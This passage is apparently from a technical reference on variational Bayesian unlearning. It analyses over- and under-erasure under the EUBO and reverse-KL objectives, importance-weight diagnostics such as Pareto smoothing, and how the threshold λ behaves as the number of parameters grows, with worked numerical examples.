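The target itself causes the over-erasure, since the EUBO mean in the table equals the target's mean. The exact minimiser of rKL also has this mean, so any protection rKL offers against over-erasure must come from how the optimiser estimates rKL.

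### Why mean-field posteriors are too wide in the wrong direction

This explanation is consistent with mean-field inference's reputation for underestimating variance. In the example, q gives each parameter a variance of 1/(1+k), which is smaller than the correct value of (1+k)/(1+2k). But the erased observation is about the sum θ₁ + θ₂, whose variance should be 2/(1+2k), and q overestimates it as 2/(1+k).

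Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, show that this is the usual pattern in Bayesian linear regression when the Gaussian prior has the same variance in every direction. They prove that the mean-field posterior is too wide along the direction in which the training inputs vary most, unless it agrees with the exact posterior. Its predictive variance, averaged over the training inputs, is also at least as large as the exact one. Erased examples come from the training data, so on average they constrain the parameters in directions where q is too wide.

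Odgers and colleagues also prove that the ratios of mean-field to exact variance along the principal axes of the exact posterior average to one, so if q is too narrow in some directions, it must be too wide in others. In the two-parameter example, the ratio is (1+2k)/(1+k) for the sum and 1/(1+k) for the difference. If the data inform only a few directions and q is too narrow in the many others, q must be far too wide in those few. In an extreme case, where all training inputs lie on one diagonal line, the variance of the mean-field predictions approaches that of the prior as the number of parameters grows. With 1,024 parameters, the predictions were almost indistinguishable from the prior's, although the data had changed the exact posterior considerably.

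This matters for unlearning because the division removes information that q never contained. If we extend the two-parameter example to P parameters, with one erased observation of their sum, (P−1)k replaces k in the formula for the mean (again this reference's own calculation). With 101 parameters, the target becomes improper at k = 0.01. Part of this growth occurs because the observation carries more information about the sum when the sum has more terms. If we rescale the observation to have the same precision κ along its own direction whatever the number of parameters, the target becomes improper at κ = P/(P−1). For large models, the mean-field target therefore becomes improper once the erased data are about as informative in some direction as the prior and the remaining data together.

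Odgers and colleagues proved their results only for linear regression. As preliminary evidence for neural networks, they trained two networks on the same one-dimensional data. The network with hidden layers of 512 units had substantially wider uncertainty bands than the one with 16, even where there was training data.

Choosing a different mean-field fit can make the problem worse. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, prove that if the posterior has correlations, a factorised approximation can match at most one of three things: the variance of each parameter, the diagonal of the precision matrix, or the overall volume of the distribution (the determinant of its covariance matrix). Ordinary variational inference matches the precisions. By this reference's own calculation for the two-parameter example, the target becomes improper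 from k = 1 with ordinary variational inference, from k = 0.81 with an approximation that matches the volume, and from k = 0.71 with one that matches the variances. An operator who widens q to correct its overconfidence about single parameters therefore causes catastrophic unlearning at a smaller k.

Montcho and colleagues conclude from the form of the retention term that a more accurate full-data posterior should give better unlearning. The example supports this if "accurate" means accurate in the directions that the erased data inform. An approximation with the full covariance matrix would be exact here, and erasure would return both means to 0 for every k.

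### A proper target in the wrong place

The shape of the posterior can also cause over-erasure, even with a single parameter, where there are no correlations to ignore. Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no label. For an input of 1, the probability of a positive label is σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). In another example constructed for this reference, the prior is N(0, 1.68), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.68, and the training data are ten positive labels, all with input 1. The Laplace approximation to the posterior is about N(2, 0.61).

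If we erase all ten labels, retraining gives back the prior, with a mean of 0. Dividing the Laplace approximation by the ten likelihood factors gives a proper target with a single peak, but the peak is near −4. The best Gaussian candidate under the EUBO has a mean of about −3.9 and a variance of about 0.7. Before erasure, the model gave a new positive label a probability of 86%. Retraining would lower this to 50%, but erasure lowers it to about 3%, as if the model had been trained on negative labels.

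The cause is the Gaussian approximation's left tail, which is too high. At θ = −4, the exact posterior density is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ of its peak value, because this value of θ makes ten positive labels extremely improbable. The Gaussian's density there is about 10⁻¹³ of its peak value. Both densities are negligible for prediction, but relative to the peak, the Gaussian is about 390,000 times too high. Dividing the Gaussian by the likelihood, which is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ at that point, makes the target's density at −4 about a thousand times its density at 0.

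This error comes from the skew of the exact posterior. The Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred at 2, matches the posterior's curvature at the peak by construction, but the posterior falls more steeply on the left. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, notes that the posterior in Bayesian logistic regression is typically skewed for small samples and approaches a Gaussian as the data set grows. Variational inference would hardly help here, because the Gaussian it fits is about N(2.1, 0.61) and the target still peaks near −3.9.

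The following table shows how many labels the operator can erase before this happens. The starting distribution is always the Laplace approximation to the posterior given all ten labels.

| Labels erased, out of ten | Peak of the estimated target | Peak of the retrained posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 7 | −1.4 | 1.2 |
| 8 | −2.5 | 0.9 |
| 10 | −4.0 | 0 |

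Erasing one label is almost exact, and erasing half of them overshoots only a little, but going from six erased labels to seven moves the peak from 1.1 to −1.4. An operator who tested the method only on small requests would not see this jump. The slope of the log target at θ is the sum of two terms. The Gaussian contributes 1.645 · (2 − θ), which pulls the peak toward 2, and the n erased labels contribute −n · σ(−θ), which pushes it to the left. With six labels, the two terms balance at 1.1. With seven, the labels' term is slightly larger in magnitude all the way from 2 to −1.4, so the log target has no peak in between where the candidate could settle.

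Nguyen and colleagues also conclude that the danger of erasing too much depends on how far the erased data moved the posterior, especially into regions where q(θ|D) is small. They expect this movement to be small in practice, because requests usually concern few examples and real data sets contain a lot of redundancy. They attribute the limits of their methods on informative erased data to not knowing how q(θ|D) differs from the exact posterior. In the logistic example, the operator has N(2, 0.61) and the erased labels, but cannot tell from them that the left tail is wrong.

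### Which likelihoods can make the target improper?

The logistic target was wrong but proper, while the targets in the linear examples could be improper, because the inverse likelihoods grow at different rates for extreme parameters. A Gaussian density falls like the exponential of a negative quadratic, so the target is proper whenever the inverse likelihood grows more slowly than the density falls.

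For logistic regression it always does. The negative log-likelihood of one example with input vector x and label y (0 or 1) is

log(1 + e^(x·θ)) − y · (x·θ)

and this is at most log 2 + |x·θ|. *Score-Repellent Monte Carlo* (2026) gives its derivatives. The gradient is (σ(x·θ) − y) · x, which never exceeds the length of x, and the curvature factor σ(1−σ) is at most 1/4 and vanishes in the tails. The inverse likelihood of any number of examples thus grows at most like the exponential of a linear function, and a Gaussian outweighs it eventually. This holds for every Gaussian q, however badly it fits, and for any finite number of erased examples. It does not hold for approximations with heavier tails, such as one that falls only like e^(−|θ|).

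By the same argument, the overshoot is bounded. Multiplying a Gaussian of variance v by e^(−cθ) shifts its mean by −cv without changing its variance. In the left tail, the ten erased labels have almost exactly this effect with c = 10, so the mean can move left by at most about 10 × 0.61 = 6.1, from 2 to −4.1. More erased labels or a wider q would allow a larger error, but it would still be finite.

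With squared-error loss, which corresponds to Gaussian noise, the negative log-likelihood is itself quadratic. Its inverse grows as fast as the Gaussian falls, and the outcome depends on which of the two has the larger coefficient. For one erased observation with input x and noise variance s², and for a Gaussian q, the target is proper exactly when

variance of x·θ under q < s²

This condition (derived for this reference) requires q to be more certain about the model's prediction for the erased example than a single noisy measurement of it would be. An exact posterior always meets the condition, because it includes that measurement along with other information. In the two-parameter example, the condition is 2/(1+k) < 1/k, which again gives k < 1. An operator can check it before erasing anything, since it involves only q, the erased example and the noise variance. However, passing the check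 guarantees only a proper target, and the example at k = 0.9 passes but still ends at −9.

Statisticians met a similar condition when they used division to leave observations out of a fitted model. In *Case-deletion importance sampling estimators*, Epifani, MacEachern and Peruggia (2008) weight draws from the full-data posterior by the inverse likelihood of the deleted observations. The average weight is the area under the quotient. They prove that, in linear models, whether the r-th power of the weights has a finite average depends on the sample size, the residuals and the leverage of the deleted observations, which measures how strongly they determine their own fitted values. The leverage of a single observation lies between 0 and 1, and it must be below 1/r for this average to be finite. With r = 1 and a known noise variance, this is the condition above for a flat prior and an exact posterior.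 So even with an exact posterior, influential observations are harder to divide out reliably, and an approximate posterior that is too wide raises the effective leverage further.

The guarantee for logistic regression also covers a neural network classifier in which only the last layer is uncertain, because the scores are linear in those weights. It doesn't extend to networks in which earlier layers are uncertain too. In a network with L layers of weights, rectified linear units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged) and no bias terms, multiplying all weights by t multiplies the scores by t^L. For weights that misclassify an erased example, its negative log-likelihood then grows roughly like t^L. With three or more layers, this is faster than the quadratic exponent of any Gaussian, so the estimated target is always improper, by this reference's own argument.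 An optimiser may still find a local minimum near q and return a usable model, since the region where the target grows can be very far away.

Rawat and colleagues raise a related worry that flexible models may be able to give the erased data a likelihood of zero, which leaves the forgetting term with no lower limit. They also consider driving the likelihood that low too aggressive, because it does not reflect the model's prior assumptions. They suggest investigating objectives that maximise the entropy of the predictions on the erased data, so that the model becomes uncertain about those examples instead of confidently wrong.

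## What changes when the KL divergence is reversed?

In practice, an optimiser estimates both objectives from random draws, and reversing the divergence changes where those draws come from. The EUBO averages over the candidate, so its draws come from the candidate and can follow it into regions where q(θ|D) is badly wrong. rKL averages over the estimated target, but Nguyen and colleagues rewrite that average so that all draws come from q(θ|D), which stays fixed during unlearning.

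### From the divergence to weighted maximum likelihood

By definition, for a candidate u(θ),

KL[p̃ ‖ u] = E_p̃[log p̃(θ|D_r)] − E_p̃[log u(θ)]

The first term does not involve the candidate, so minimising the divergence means maximising the average log-density of the candidate under the estimated target. Nobody has draws from the target, but it equals q(θ|D) / (Z · p(D_e|θ)), where Z is the area that rescales it to one. Writing out the average as an integral and substituting this expression gives

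E_p̃[log u(θ)] = (1/Z) · E_q[ log u(θ) / p(D_e|θ) ]

The operator therefore maximises the average on the right, taken under q(θ|D). The area Z only scales the objective, so its value does not matter as long as it is finite.

With draws θ₁, …, θ_S from q(θ|D), the objective becomes

Σ w_s · log u(θ_s), with w_s = 1/p(D_e|θ_s)

This is weighted maximum likelihood. Ordinary maximum likelihood would fit the candidate to the draws and return something close to q(θ|D). The weights give more influence to draws under which the erased data were improbable. In the coin example, where two heads and a tail are erased, a draw at θ = 2/3 has weight 6.75, one at 0.5 has weight 8 and one at 0.3 has weight 15.9. The weighted draws are therefore more spread out than the originals, as they should be when the estimate is based on three fewer tosses.

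This technique is called importance sampling, and it weights draws from one distribution to represent another. For a Gaussian candidate, the best fit has a closed form, which uses the weighted mean and covariance of the draws. A mean-field candidate keeps only the variances from that covariance.

### The procedure

Nguyen and colleagues use gradient steps, which also work for candidates without a closed-form fit:

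1. Set the candidate equal to q(θ|D), which they found to speed up convergence.
2. Draw a batch of parameter settings from q(θ|D).
3. Compute the likelihood of all the erased data under each draw, and take its inverse as the weight.
4. Change the candidate slightly so as to raise the weighted sum of its log-densities at the draws.
5. Repeat from step 2 with fresh draws until the candidate settles.

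They use RMSProp for step 4, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. RMSProp is an optimiser that divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients.

Because of step 3, rKL takes more computation than the EUBO when there are many examples to erase. The EUBO uses the logarithm of the likelihood, which is a sum over examples, so summing over a random tenth of them and multiplying by ten gives the right value on average. rKL uses the inverse likelihood, which is a product over examples, so scaling up the result from a subset gives the wrong value on average. In an experiment with 100,000 erased flight records, Nguyen and colleagues therefore used batches of 10,000 records for the EUBO but the entire erased set at every step for rKL. However, the weights in rKL do not depend on the candidate, so it needs only the value of the likelihood at each draw, not its gradient.

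### Does a wider candidate prevent over-erasure?

Nguyen and colleagues give two reasons why rKL is more stable than the EUBO. First, minimising rKL overestimates the variance of the estimated target, while minimising the EUBO underestimates it. Second, rKL uses samples from q(θ|D), which seldom come from the low-density region where q is unreliable.

We can test the first reason on the two-parameter example, because both exact minimisers can be calculated (these calculations were again done for this reference). The erased observation has precision k, retraining gives each parameter mean 0 and variance 1, and the estimated target has the precision matrix [[1, −k], [−k, 1]].

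| | Mean of each parameter | Variance of each parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0 | 1 |
| EUBO | −k/(1−k) | 1 |
| rKL | −k/(1−k) | 1/(1−k²) |

Reversing the divergence does not reduce the overshoot, because both objectives give the same mean. At k = 0.9, that mean is −9. The rKL candidate is wider than the EUBO candidate, with a variance of 5.3, but it is still unusable because it is centred on −9. KL[candidate ‖ retrained posterior] is 84 for rKL and 81 for the EUBO.

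The extra variance is also a property of the exact minimiser, so a fit to a limited number of draws may not have it. If one draw has nearly all the weight, the best-fitting Gaussian narrows around that draw. In the logistic example below, the final candidate is narrower than the estimated target.

### How a limited number of draws prevents it

The second reason is more convincing. A Gaussian candidate fitted to weighted draws from q(θ|D) has a mean between the lowest and highest draws, whatever the weights, because a weighted mean can't lie outside the range of the numbers it averages.

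In the logistic example, q(θ|D) is N(2, 0.61), the operator erases all ten positive labels, and retraining would give a mean of 0. The estimated target peaks near −4. The lowest of 100 draws from q lies near 0, and only about one draw in 10¹⁴ falls below −4. With 100 draws, rKL therefore can't reach the false peak, but the EUBO can because its draws come from the candidate distribution and move lower as the candidate does.

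The next table shows the results for rKL, calculated for this reference. The draws are spaced evenly over the quantiles of q to remove chance from the comparison. Random draws would give results scattered around these values.

| Number of draws | Lowest draw | Mean of the rKL candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.8 | −1.5 |
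| unlimited | – | −3.9 |

With 100 draws, the result is quite good. The probability of a positive label falls from 86% to about 61%, compared with 50% for retraining and about 3% for the EUBO. But the mean keeps falling as the number of draws grows, and it passes the correct value before 1,000 draws. After that, more draws make the result worse, which is unusual for a sampling method.

The two-parameter example behaves in the same way. The entries are the mean of each parameter under the rKL candidate, calculated as before.

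| k | 100 draws | 10,000 draws | Unlimited draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.20 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.45 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 0.0 | −0.57 | −9 |

It is a coincidence that 100 draws give almost exactly the retrained mean in every row. The procedure is not designed to reach 0, and in the logistic example it stops at 0.5 with the same number of draws. At k = 1, the target is improper and the exact objective is infinite, but 100 draws still give a mean of about 0, so the operator could not tell from that result that the target does not exist.

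So the protection comes from the estimate, not the objective. Nguyen and colleagues are right that draws from the unreliable region are rare, but in the exact average the enormous weights of these draws more than make up for their rarity. In the logistic example, a draw at −4 would have a weight of about 3 × 10¹⁷, while 100 typical draws have an average weight of about 22. A run is safe only because it ends long before such a draw turns up.

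Taking fresh draws at every step, as Nguyen and colleagues do, changes this less than one might expect. If the candidate's mean lies below every draw in a batch, that batch pushes it back up. If an extreme draw occurs, RMSProp limits its effect. With common settings and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, a single step moves a parameter by at most about 0.001, however large the weight. Thousands of small batches should therefore overshoot less than one sample containing the same draws. This argument is also the reference's own, and it implies that the batch size and the optimiser influence how much rKL erases.

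### The price is under-erasure

The same limit applies when the correct answer lies outside the range of the draws. Suppose a model has one parameter, the prior and the remaining data give N(0, 1), and the likelihood of the erased data has a mean of 3.03 and a precision of 99. The full-data posterior is then N(3, 0.01). If q(θ|D) equals this posterior exactly, the estimated target is the retrained posterior and the EUBO has the right minimiser.

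With 100 evenly spaced draws, which run from about 2.74 to 3.26, rKL returns a mean of 2.92 and a standard deviation of 0.16. Retraining gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so rKL has erased almost nothing. Reaching 0 would take a draw 30 standard deviations from the mean of q. In this example q contains no error for rKL to protect against, but the limited range of the draws restricts rKL in the same way whether or not q is reliable outside that range.

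Under-erasure is harder to notice than over-erasure. An under-erased model still makes sensible predictions, perhaps better ones than the retrained model, because it keeps information that retraining would have lost. This is not catastrophic unlearning, but it may be the worse outcome for a person who asked for their data to be removed.

Nguyen and colleagues expect most erasure requests to move the posterior only a little. That holds when the erased examples are drawn at random from a large, redundant data set, but not when they are the only examples of their kind.

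### The same weights in leave-one-out cross-validation

The weights in rKL are the ones Epifani and colleagues studied for deleted observations. Statisticians have used them since the early 1990s for leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes one observation at a time, so that they don't have to refit the model after each removal. The results on when these weights fail also apply to rKL.

The usual error estimates for a weighted average require the weights to have finite variance. Silva and Zanella (2022) prove in *Robust leave-one-out cross-validation for high-dimensional Bayesian models* that, for Bayesian linear regression with a Gaussian prior, the estimate has finite variance exactly when the leverage of the removed observation is below 0.5. At a leverage of 0.5, the observation contributes as much to its own prediction as the prior and all the other data combined.

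In the two-parameter example, the leverage of the erased observation is 2k/(1+2k) under the exact posterior, so the variance of the importance weights becomes infinite at k = 1/2. A mean-field q(θ|D) is too wide in the direction of the observation, which raises the effective leverage to 2k/(1+k). The variance is then infinite from k = 1/3, although the target stays proper up to k = 1. A condition in *Post-stratified importance sampling* (Yao and Tikhonov, 2026) gives the same threshold. For two Gaussians with a common centre, the mean of the squared weights is infinite when the target's variance is at least twice that of the sampling distribution. Along θ₁ + θ₂, the target's variance is 2/(1−k) and q(θ|D)'s is 2/(1+k), so the ratio reaches 2 at k = 1/3.

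With infinite variance, the estimate still converges, but possibly too slowly to be useful. Silva and Zanella simulated regressions with 100 observations and 100 parameters. The mean squared error should fall in inverse proportion to the number of draws, but it fell roughly as the number of draws to the power −0.09. At that rate, halving the error takes more than a thousand times as many draws. They also show that infinite variance is normal for large models. With a flat prior, the estimate must have infinite variance for at least one observation once the number of parameters reaches half the number of observations. With a proper prior and a growing number of independent, standardised inputs, the variance becomes infinite for every observation if the prior variance of a prediction exceeds the noise variance, as it does under most common priors.

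Finite variance does not guarantee a usable estimate either. The logistic weights have finite variance for any Gaussian q, because they grow only exponentially in the tail. But with all ten labels erased, the average squared weight is about 10²⁶ times the square of the average weight. The lowest of the 100 evenly spaced draws carries 49% of the total weight, and by the standard formula for effective sample size, the 100 weighted draws are worth about four unweighted ones. Yao and Tikhonov note that the number of draws required generally grows exponentially with the discrepancy between the two distributions. If the discrepancy grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the number of draws required then grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

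In cross-validation, the draws come from the full-data posterior itself, usually by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The weighted average then converges to the right answer, so anything that speeds up convergence is an improvement. In unlearning, the draws come from q(θ|D), and the weighted average converges to the estimated target instead. Speeding up convergence with a remedy from cross-validation can therefore bring back the over-erasure that slow convergence was preventing.

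### Pareto smoothing and its diagnostic

*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard way to stabilise the weights. The method fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for the tails of other distributions, to the largest weights (20 of them for 100 draws). It then replaces these weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution, capped at the largest original weight. This reduces the variance but adds a small bias.

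The fit also estimates the shape of the tail, which they write k̂ (unrelated to the k in the example). A larger k̂ means a heavier tail. The variance is infinite if k̂ is above 0.5, and the mean is also infinite if k̂ is 1 or more. They treat an estimate from S draws as unreliable if k̂ exceeds the smaller of 0.7 and 1 − 1/log₁₀(S). This limit is 0.5 for 100 draws and 0.7 for more than about 2,000.

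This check works unchanged for unlearning because it uses only the weights, which rKL already computes. In the two-parameter example, the true tail shape equals the effective leverage, 2k/(1+k), by this reference's calculation. Requests with k above 1/3 therefore fail at 100 draws. Those that pass have an ideal mean no lower than −0.5, which is half as far from the correct value as before erasure. The looser limit for large samples allows requests up to k = 0.54. At that value the ideal mean is −1.17, and complete convergence would leave the model worse off than no erasure. Both limits concern only how reliably the weighted average converges. In unlearning it may converge to the wrong distribution, so an operator has reason to keep to the limit of 0.5.

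In the logistic example, a simple estimate from the 20 largest of 100 evenly spaced weights gives a tail shape of about 0.4 for three erased labels, 0.6 for five and 1.2 for ten. The peak of the estimated target jumps to the wrong side at seven labels. The check would have stopped the operator before that point, but it would also have refused five and six labels, where the target is still nearly right. With only 20 weights to fit, a real estimate would be noisier.

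Smoothing itself does less for unlearning. It would make rKL's answer more repeatable from run to run, but it would not fix under-erasure, nor would it bring back the overshoot, because the weighted mean stays within the range of the draws. An older method caps each weight at √S times the average, where S is the number of draws. For ten erased labels and 100 draws, this moves the rKL mean from 0.5 to 0.8, further from the retrained value of 0. In high dimensions smoothing hardly helps. In the simulations by Silva and Zanella, it never reduced the squared error by more than a factor of two. On a bladder cancer data set with 93 patients, the tail shape exceeded 0.7 for 24% of the patients when the model had half as many parameters as patients, and for 99% when it had twice as many.

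### Which other remedies could transfer?

Where the weights fail, *Bayesian model selection in the M-open setting* (2020) recommends ordinary cross-validation for the observation concerned, which means refitting the model without it. The counterpart in unlearning is to retrain on the remaining data, which the operator must have kept. The tail-shape check indicates which requests need this, and the others can still be handled without retraining.

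Another group of remedies moves the draws towards the target. In *Adaptive sequential Monte Carlo for structured cross validation in Bayesian hierarchical models*, Han and Gelman (2025) remove data gradually by raising its likelihood to a power that falls from one to zero in steps. Each step is small enough to keep the effective sample size at half the number of draws, and MCMC refreshes the draws between steps. They tested the method on 919 radon measurements from 85 Minnesota counties, removing one county at a time, which would take up to 21 hours with full refits. Pareto smoothing did well for counties with few measurements and worse as the number grew, while the gradual method stayed close to the refits throughout.

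An operator could follow the same path in unlearning by sampling from q(θ|D) / p(D_e|θ)^t and raising t from 0 to 1, without using any remaining data. If q is accurate, this corrects under-erasure. In the example with the informative erased data, the draws would move from 3 to 0. In the logistic example, they would move to −4, because moving the draws removes the restriction that protected rKL. This reference suggests a compromise that nobody appears to have tested, which is to raise t without moving the draws and stop at the largest t that passes the tail-shape check. In the logistic example this is about t = 0.4, equivalent to erasing four of the ten labels. The result is still under-erased, but the operator knows by how much.

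Silva and Zanella instead sample once from a mixture of all the leave-one-out posteriors. The weights then cannot exceed one, and the estimate has finite variance under minimal assumptions. In the simulation with 100 parameters, the squared error was almost exactly inversely proportional to the number of draws. Building the mixture requires the likelihood of every training example, so an operator would have to fit it during training, before any request arrives. It also covers only the removal of single examples, so a request to remove several at once would need a mixture designed for such groups.

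The method of Yao and Tikhonov works with existing draws. It fits one model for how the quantity of interest varies with the weight and another for the distribution of the weights, including a heavy tail, then averages the first model over the second. The resulting uncertainty estimate could be the most useful part for unlearning, because ordinary error estimates are unreliable for heavy-tailed weights. Using the method to replace the weighted mean is riskier, because the fitted tail extends beyond the largest observed weight and the estimate can therefore fall outside the range of the draws.

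*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a model with separate parameters for each group to 29,923 test results of AI agents and reports a tail shape above 0.7 for only 21 of them. Of these 21 results, 19 were the only observation in their group. Removing such an observation returns the posterior for the group's parameter almost to its prior, far from where the full-data draws lie. Deleting all of one person's data has the same effect on any parameters that belong to that person alone.

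*Partial pooling predicts cross-validation reliability* (2026) deals with this case by integrating out the group's parameter and computing weights only for the parameters that all groups share. If the other groups determine the shared parameters well, this can make the variance of the weights finite where it was infinite. In unlearning, the operator would reset the person's own parameters to their prior given the shared ones, which needs no draws, and would use rKL only for the shared parameters. The shared parameters usually change little when one person leaves, so the draws from q(θ|D) are likely to cover the region where retraining would put them.

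## What does λ control, and how should it be set?

A limited number of draws keeps rKL out of regions where the approximate posterior is unreliable. The EUBO has no such restriction, so Nguyen and colleagues add one by replacing the likelihood of the erased data with an adjusted likelihood:

p_adj(D_e|θ; λ) = p(D_e|θ) if q(θ|D) > λ · max q, and 1 otherwise

Here max q is the peak density of q(θ|D), and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Where the density exceeds λ times its peak, erasure proceeds as before. We can call this set of parameters the erasure region. Elsewhere the method divides by 1, which changes nothing.

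At λ = 1 the erasure region is empty, because the density never exceeds its peak, and the method returns q(θ|D) unchanged. At λ = 0 the region covers the whole parameter space, which gives the unadjusted EUBO. rKL can use the same adjustment, which sets the weight of every draw outside the region to 1.

Rawat and colleagues reverse the inequality in their paraphrase, so the method ignores the likelihood's gradient where the density is above the threshold. But their explanation in words is correct, because they describe the ignored draws as too far from the peak and associate larger thresholds with more retention.

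### Any positive λ gives a proper target

With a Gaussian q(θ|D), any λ above 0 makes the estimated target proper, provided the likelihood is continuous and never zero. The following argument is original to this report. The Gaussian exceeds a fraction λ of its peak only within a bounded region. On that region and its edge, a continuous, positive likelihood has a lowest value above zero, so dividing by it multiplies the density by at most a finite factor. Outside the region, the target is q(θ|D), which integrates to at most one there. The threshold therefore makes the target proper even for networks with three or more uncertain layers, whose targets are always improper without it.

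A proper target can still concentrate in the wrong place. In the two-parameter example with k = 2, the EUBO has no minimum at λ = 0, and the retrained mean of each parameter is 0. At λ = 10⁻⁹, the target's density rises up to the edge of the erasure region and then drops abruptly. It peaks in a spike where both parameters equal −1.63, at about 190,000 times its value at the peak of q(θ|D). At λ = 10⁻²⁰, the spike is at −2.92 and about 10¹⁰ times as dense. The threshold keeps the candidate from diverging, but λ now determines where it ends up.

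The logistic example, in which the operator erases all ten positive labels, shows the whole range. The approximate posterior is N(2, 0.61), and retraining would give a mean of 0. These figures are this reference's own, calculated by numerical integration.

| λ | Lower edge of the erasure region | Mean of the adjusted target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no region | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
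| 0.001 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| 10⁻⁵ | −1.7 | −1.3 |
| 10⁻⁹ | −3.0 | −2.5 |
| 0 | none | −3.9 |

With unlimited draws, rKL would also reach these means at the same λ. The right λ lies between 0.01 and 0.001, but the operator can't determine that from N(2, 0.61) or the erased labels. Nguyen and colleagues show a similar pattern in an example where they estimate the shape of a gamma distribution from 20 samples and erase the smallest five. The EUBO's candidate is close to the retrained one at λ = 0.001 and moves away from it as λ approaches zero.

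### How far erasure reaches

For a Gaussian, λ translates into a distance. The Mahalanobis distance r of a point from the peak is its distance in standard deviations, with correlations taken into account:

r² = (θ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (θ − μ)

where μ is the mean and Σ the covariance matrix. If the parameters are independent, r² is the sum of each parameter's squared distance from its mean, measured in its own standard deviations. The density at distance r is exp(−r²/2) times the peak density, so erasure acts only where

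r < √(2 ln(1/λ))

This limit is 2.1 for λ = 0.1, 4.8 for 10⁻⁵, 6.4 for 10⁻⁹ and 9.6 for 10⁻²⁰. It grows slowly as λ shrinks. Dividing λ by 100 billion, from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻²⁰, raises it by only half.

The number of parameters determines how far into the tail a given reach extends. With one parameter, 6.4 standard deviations is far out in the tail. With d parameters, r² is a sum of d squared deviations that average one each, so a typical draw lies about √d standard deviations from the peak, which is 4.5 for 20 parameters and 25.5 for 650. Hardly any draws fall near the peak of a high-dimensional Gaussian, because the region around it has so little volume. The density at a typical draw is about exp(−d/2) times the peak density, a factor of 10⁻¹⁴¹ for 650 parameters.

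The table shows the coverage of λ, meaning the share of draws from q(θ|D) that lie in the erasure region. The figures come from the chi-squared distribution of r².

| Parameters | λ = 0.1 | λ = 10⁻⁵ | λ = 10⁻⁹ | λ for 99% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 0.04 |
| 4 | 67% | 99.99% | nearly 100% | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.01% | 71% | 99.7% | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 50 | practically none | 0.04% | 20% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
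| 650 | practically none | practically none | practically none | 10⁻¹⁶⁰ |

The rows for 4, 20, 50 and 650 parameters match models that Nguyen and colleagues tested. Their classifier for two interlocking moons of synthetic data has 20 uncertain parameters, and λ = 10⁻⁹ leaves erasure active for almost every draw. Their classifier for images of clothing has 650, and the same λ leaves erasure active for about one draw in 10²⁵⁸. This would explain why they found unlearning insignificant at thresholds of 10⁻⁹ and above.

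For the model with 650 parameters, every λ above about 10⁻¹²³ covers less than 1% of the draws, and every λ below 10⁻¹⁶⁰ covers more than 99%. An operator who tries 0.1, 0.001, 10⁻⁹ and then 0 will see no erasure at the first three values, then lose all protection at 0. This may be one reason why Rawat and colleagues found unlearning highly sensitive to λ. Their network had one hidden layer of 50 units, with 151 weights and biases in total. By the same calculation, its coverage rises from 1% to 99% as λ falls from about 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁴², a range few people would think to search.

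In their experiment on flight delays, Nguyen and colleagues apply the threshold to each erased flight separately. The model is a Gaussian process, which describes an unknown function by its values at 50 chosen inputs. A draw passes the test for a flight if the joint density of those 50 values and the function's value for that flight is high enough. A draw can pass for one flight and fail for another, so it may erase only part of the data. Each test still involves all 50 values, so the threshold's effect still depends on dimension. For a 50-dimensional Gaussian, about 55%, 84% and 99.97% of draws pass the positive thresholds they report, which are 10⁻¹¹, 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻²⁰ respectively.

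### Choosing λ by coverage

Based on the table, an operator could choose the coverage first and derive λ from it, although nobody appears to have tested this. For a Gaussian, λ = exp(−c/2), where c is the value that a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom stays below with probability equal to the chosen coverage. For other distributions, an operator can take 10,000 draws from q(θ|D), sort them by density and use the density of the hundredth lowest as the cut-off. This gives 99% coverage without having to find the peak, which can be difficult for normalizing flows (flexible distributions built from neural networks). The comparison should use log densities, because single-precision numbers cannot represent values as small as 10⁻¹⁶⁰.

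In the two small examples, 99% coverage works fairly well. Retraining gives a mean of 0 in both. With unlimited draws, rKL gives a mean of 0.15 for each parameter in the two-parameter example with k = 2, and 0.8 in the logistic example. These calculations are this reference's own. Two examples are not much evidence for 99% in particular.

Coverage also works less well in high dimensions, because the erasure region must be large enough to contain draws whose many small deviations add up, and this leaves room for one large deviation in a single direction. If a candidate has the same variances as q(θ|D) but a mean shifted in one direction, then at 99% coverage half of its draws fall outside the region after a shift of 2.6 standard deviations with one parameter, about 4.2 with 20, and about 9.3 with 650. Over-erasure is often a large movement in the few directions that the erased data inform,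 so λ protects least well against it in large models.

The threshold could instead apply to x·θ, because in linear and logistic regression the likelihood of an erased example with input x depends on the parameters only through x·θ. The operator could set that likelihood to 1 wherever x·θ is more than, say, three standard deviations from its mean under q(θ|D). The cut-off would then mean the same for 20 parameters as for 650. The target would also be proper, because each likelihood would have a lowest value above zero. This suggestion is this reference's own and is also untested.

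Coverage doesn't show whether the retrained posterior lies inside the erasure region. In the earlier example with very informative erased data, q(θ|D) was exactly right and the retrained mean was 30 standard deviations away. The region reaches that far only if λ is below about 10⁻¹⁹⁵, so an operator who set λ for 99% coverage with one parameter would have erased almost nothing. The threshold treats distant values of θ the same way whether q(θ|D) is right or wrong there.

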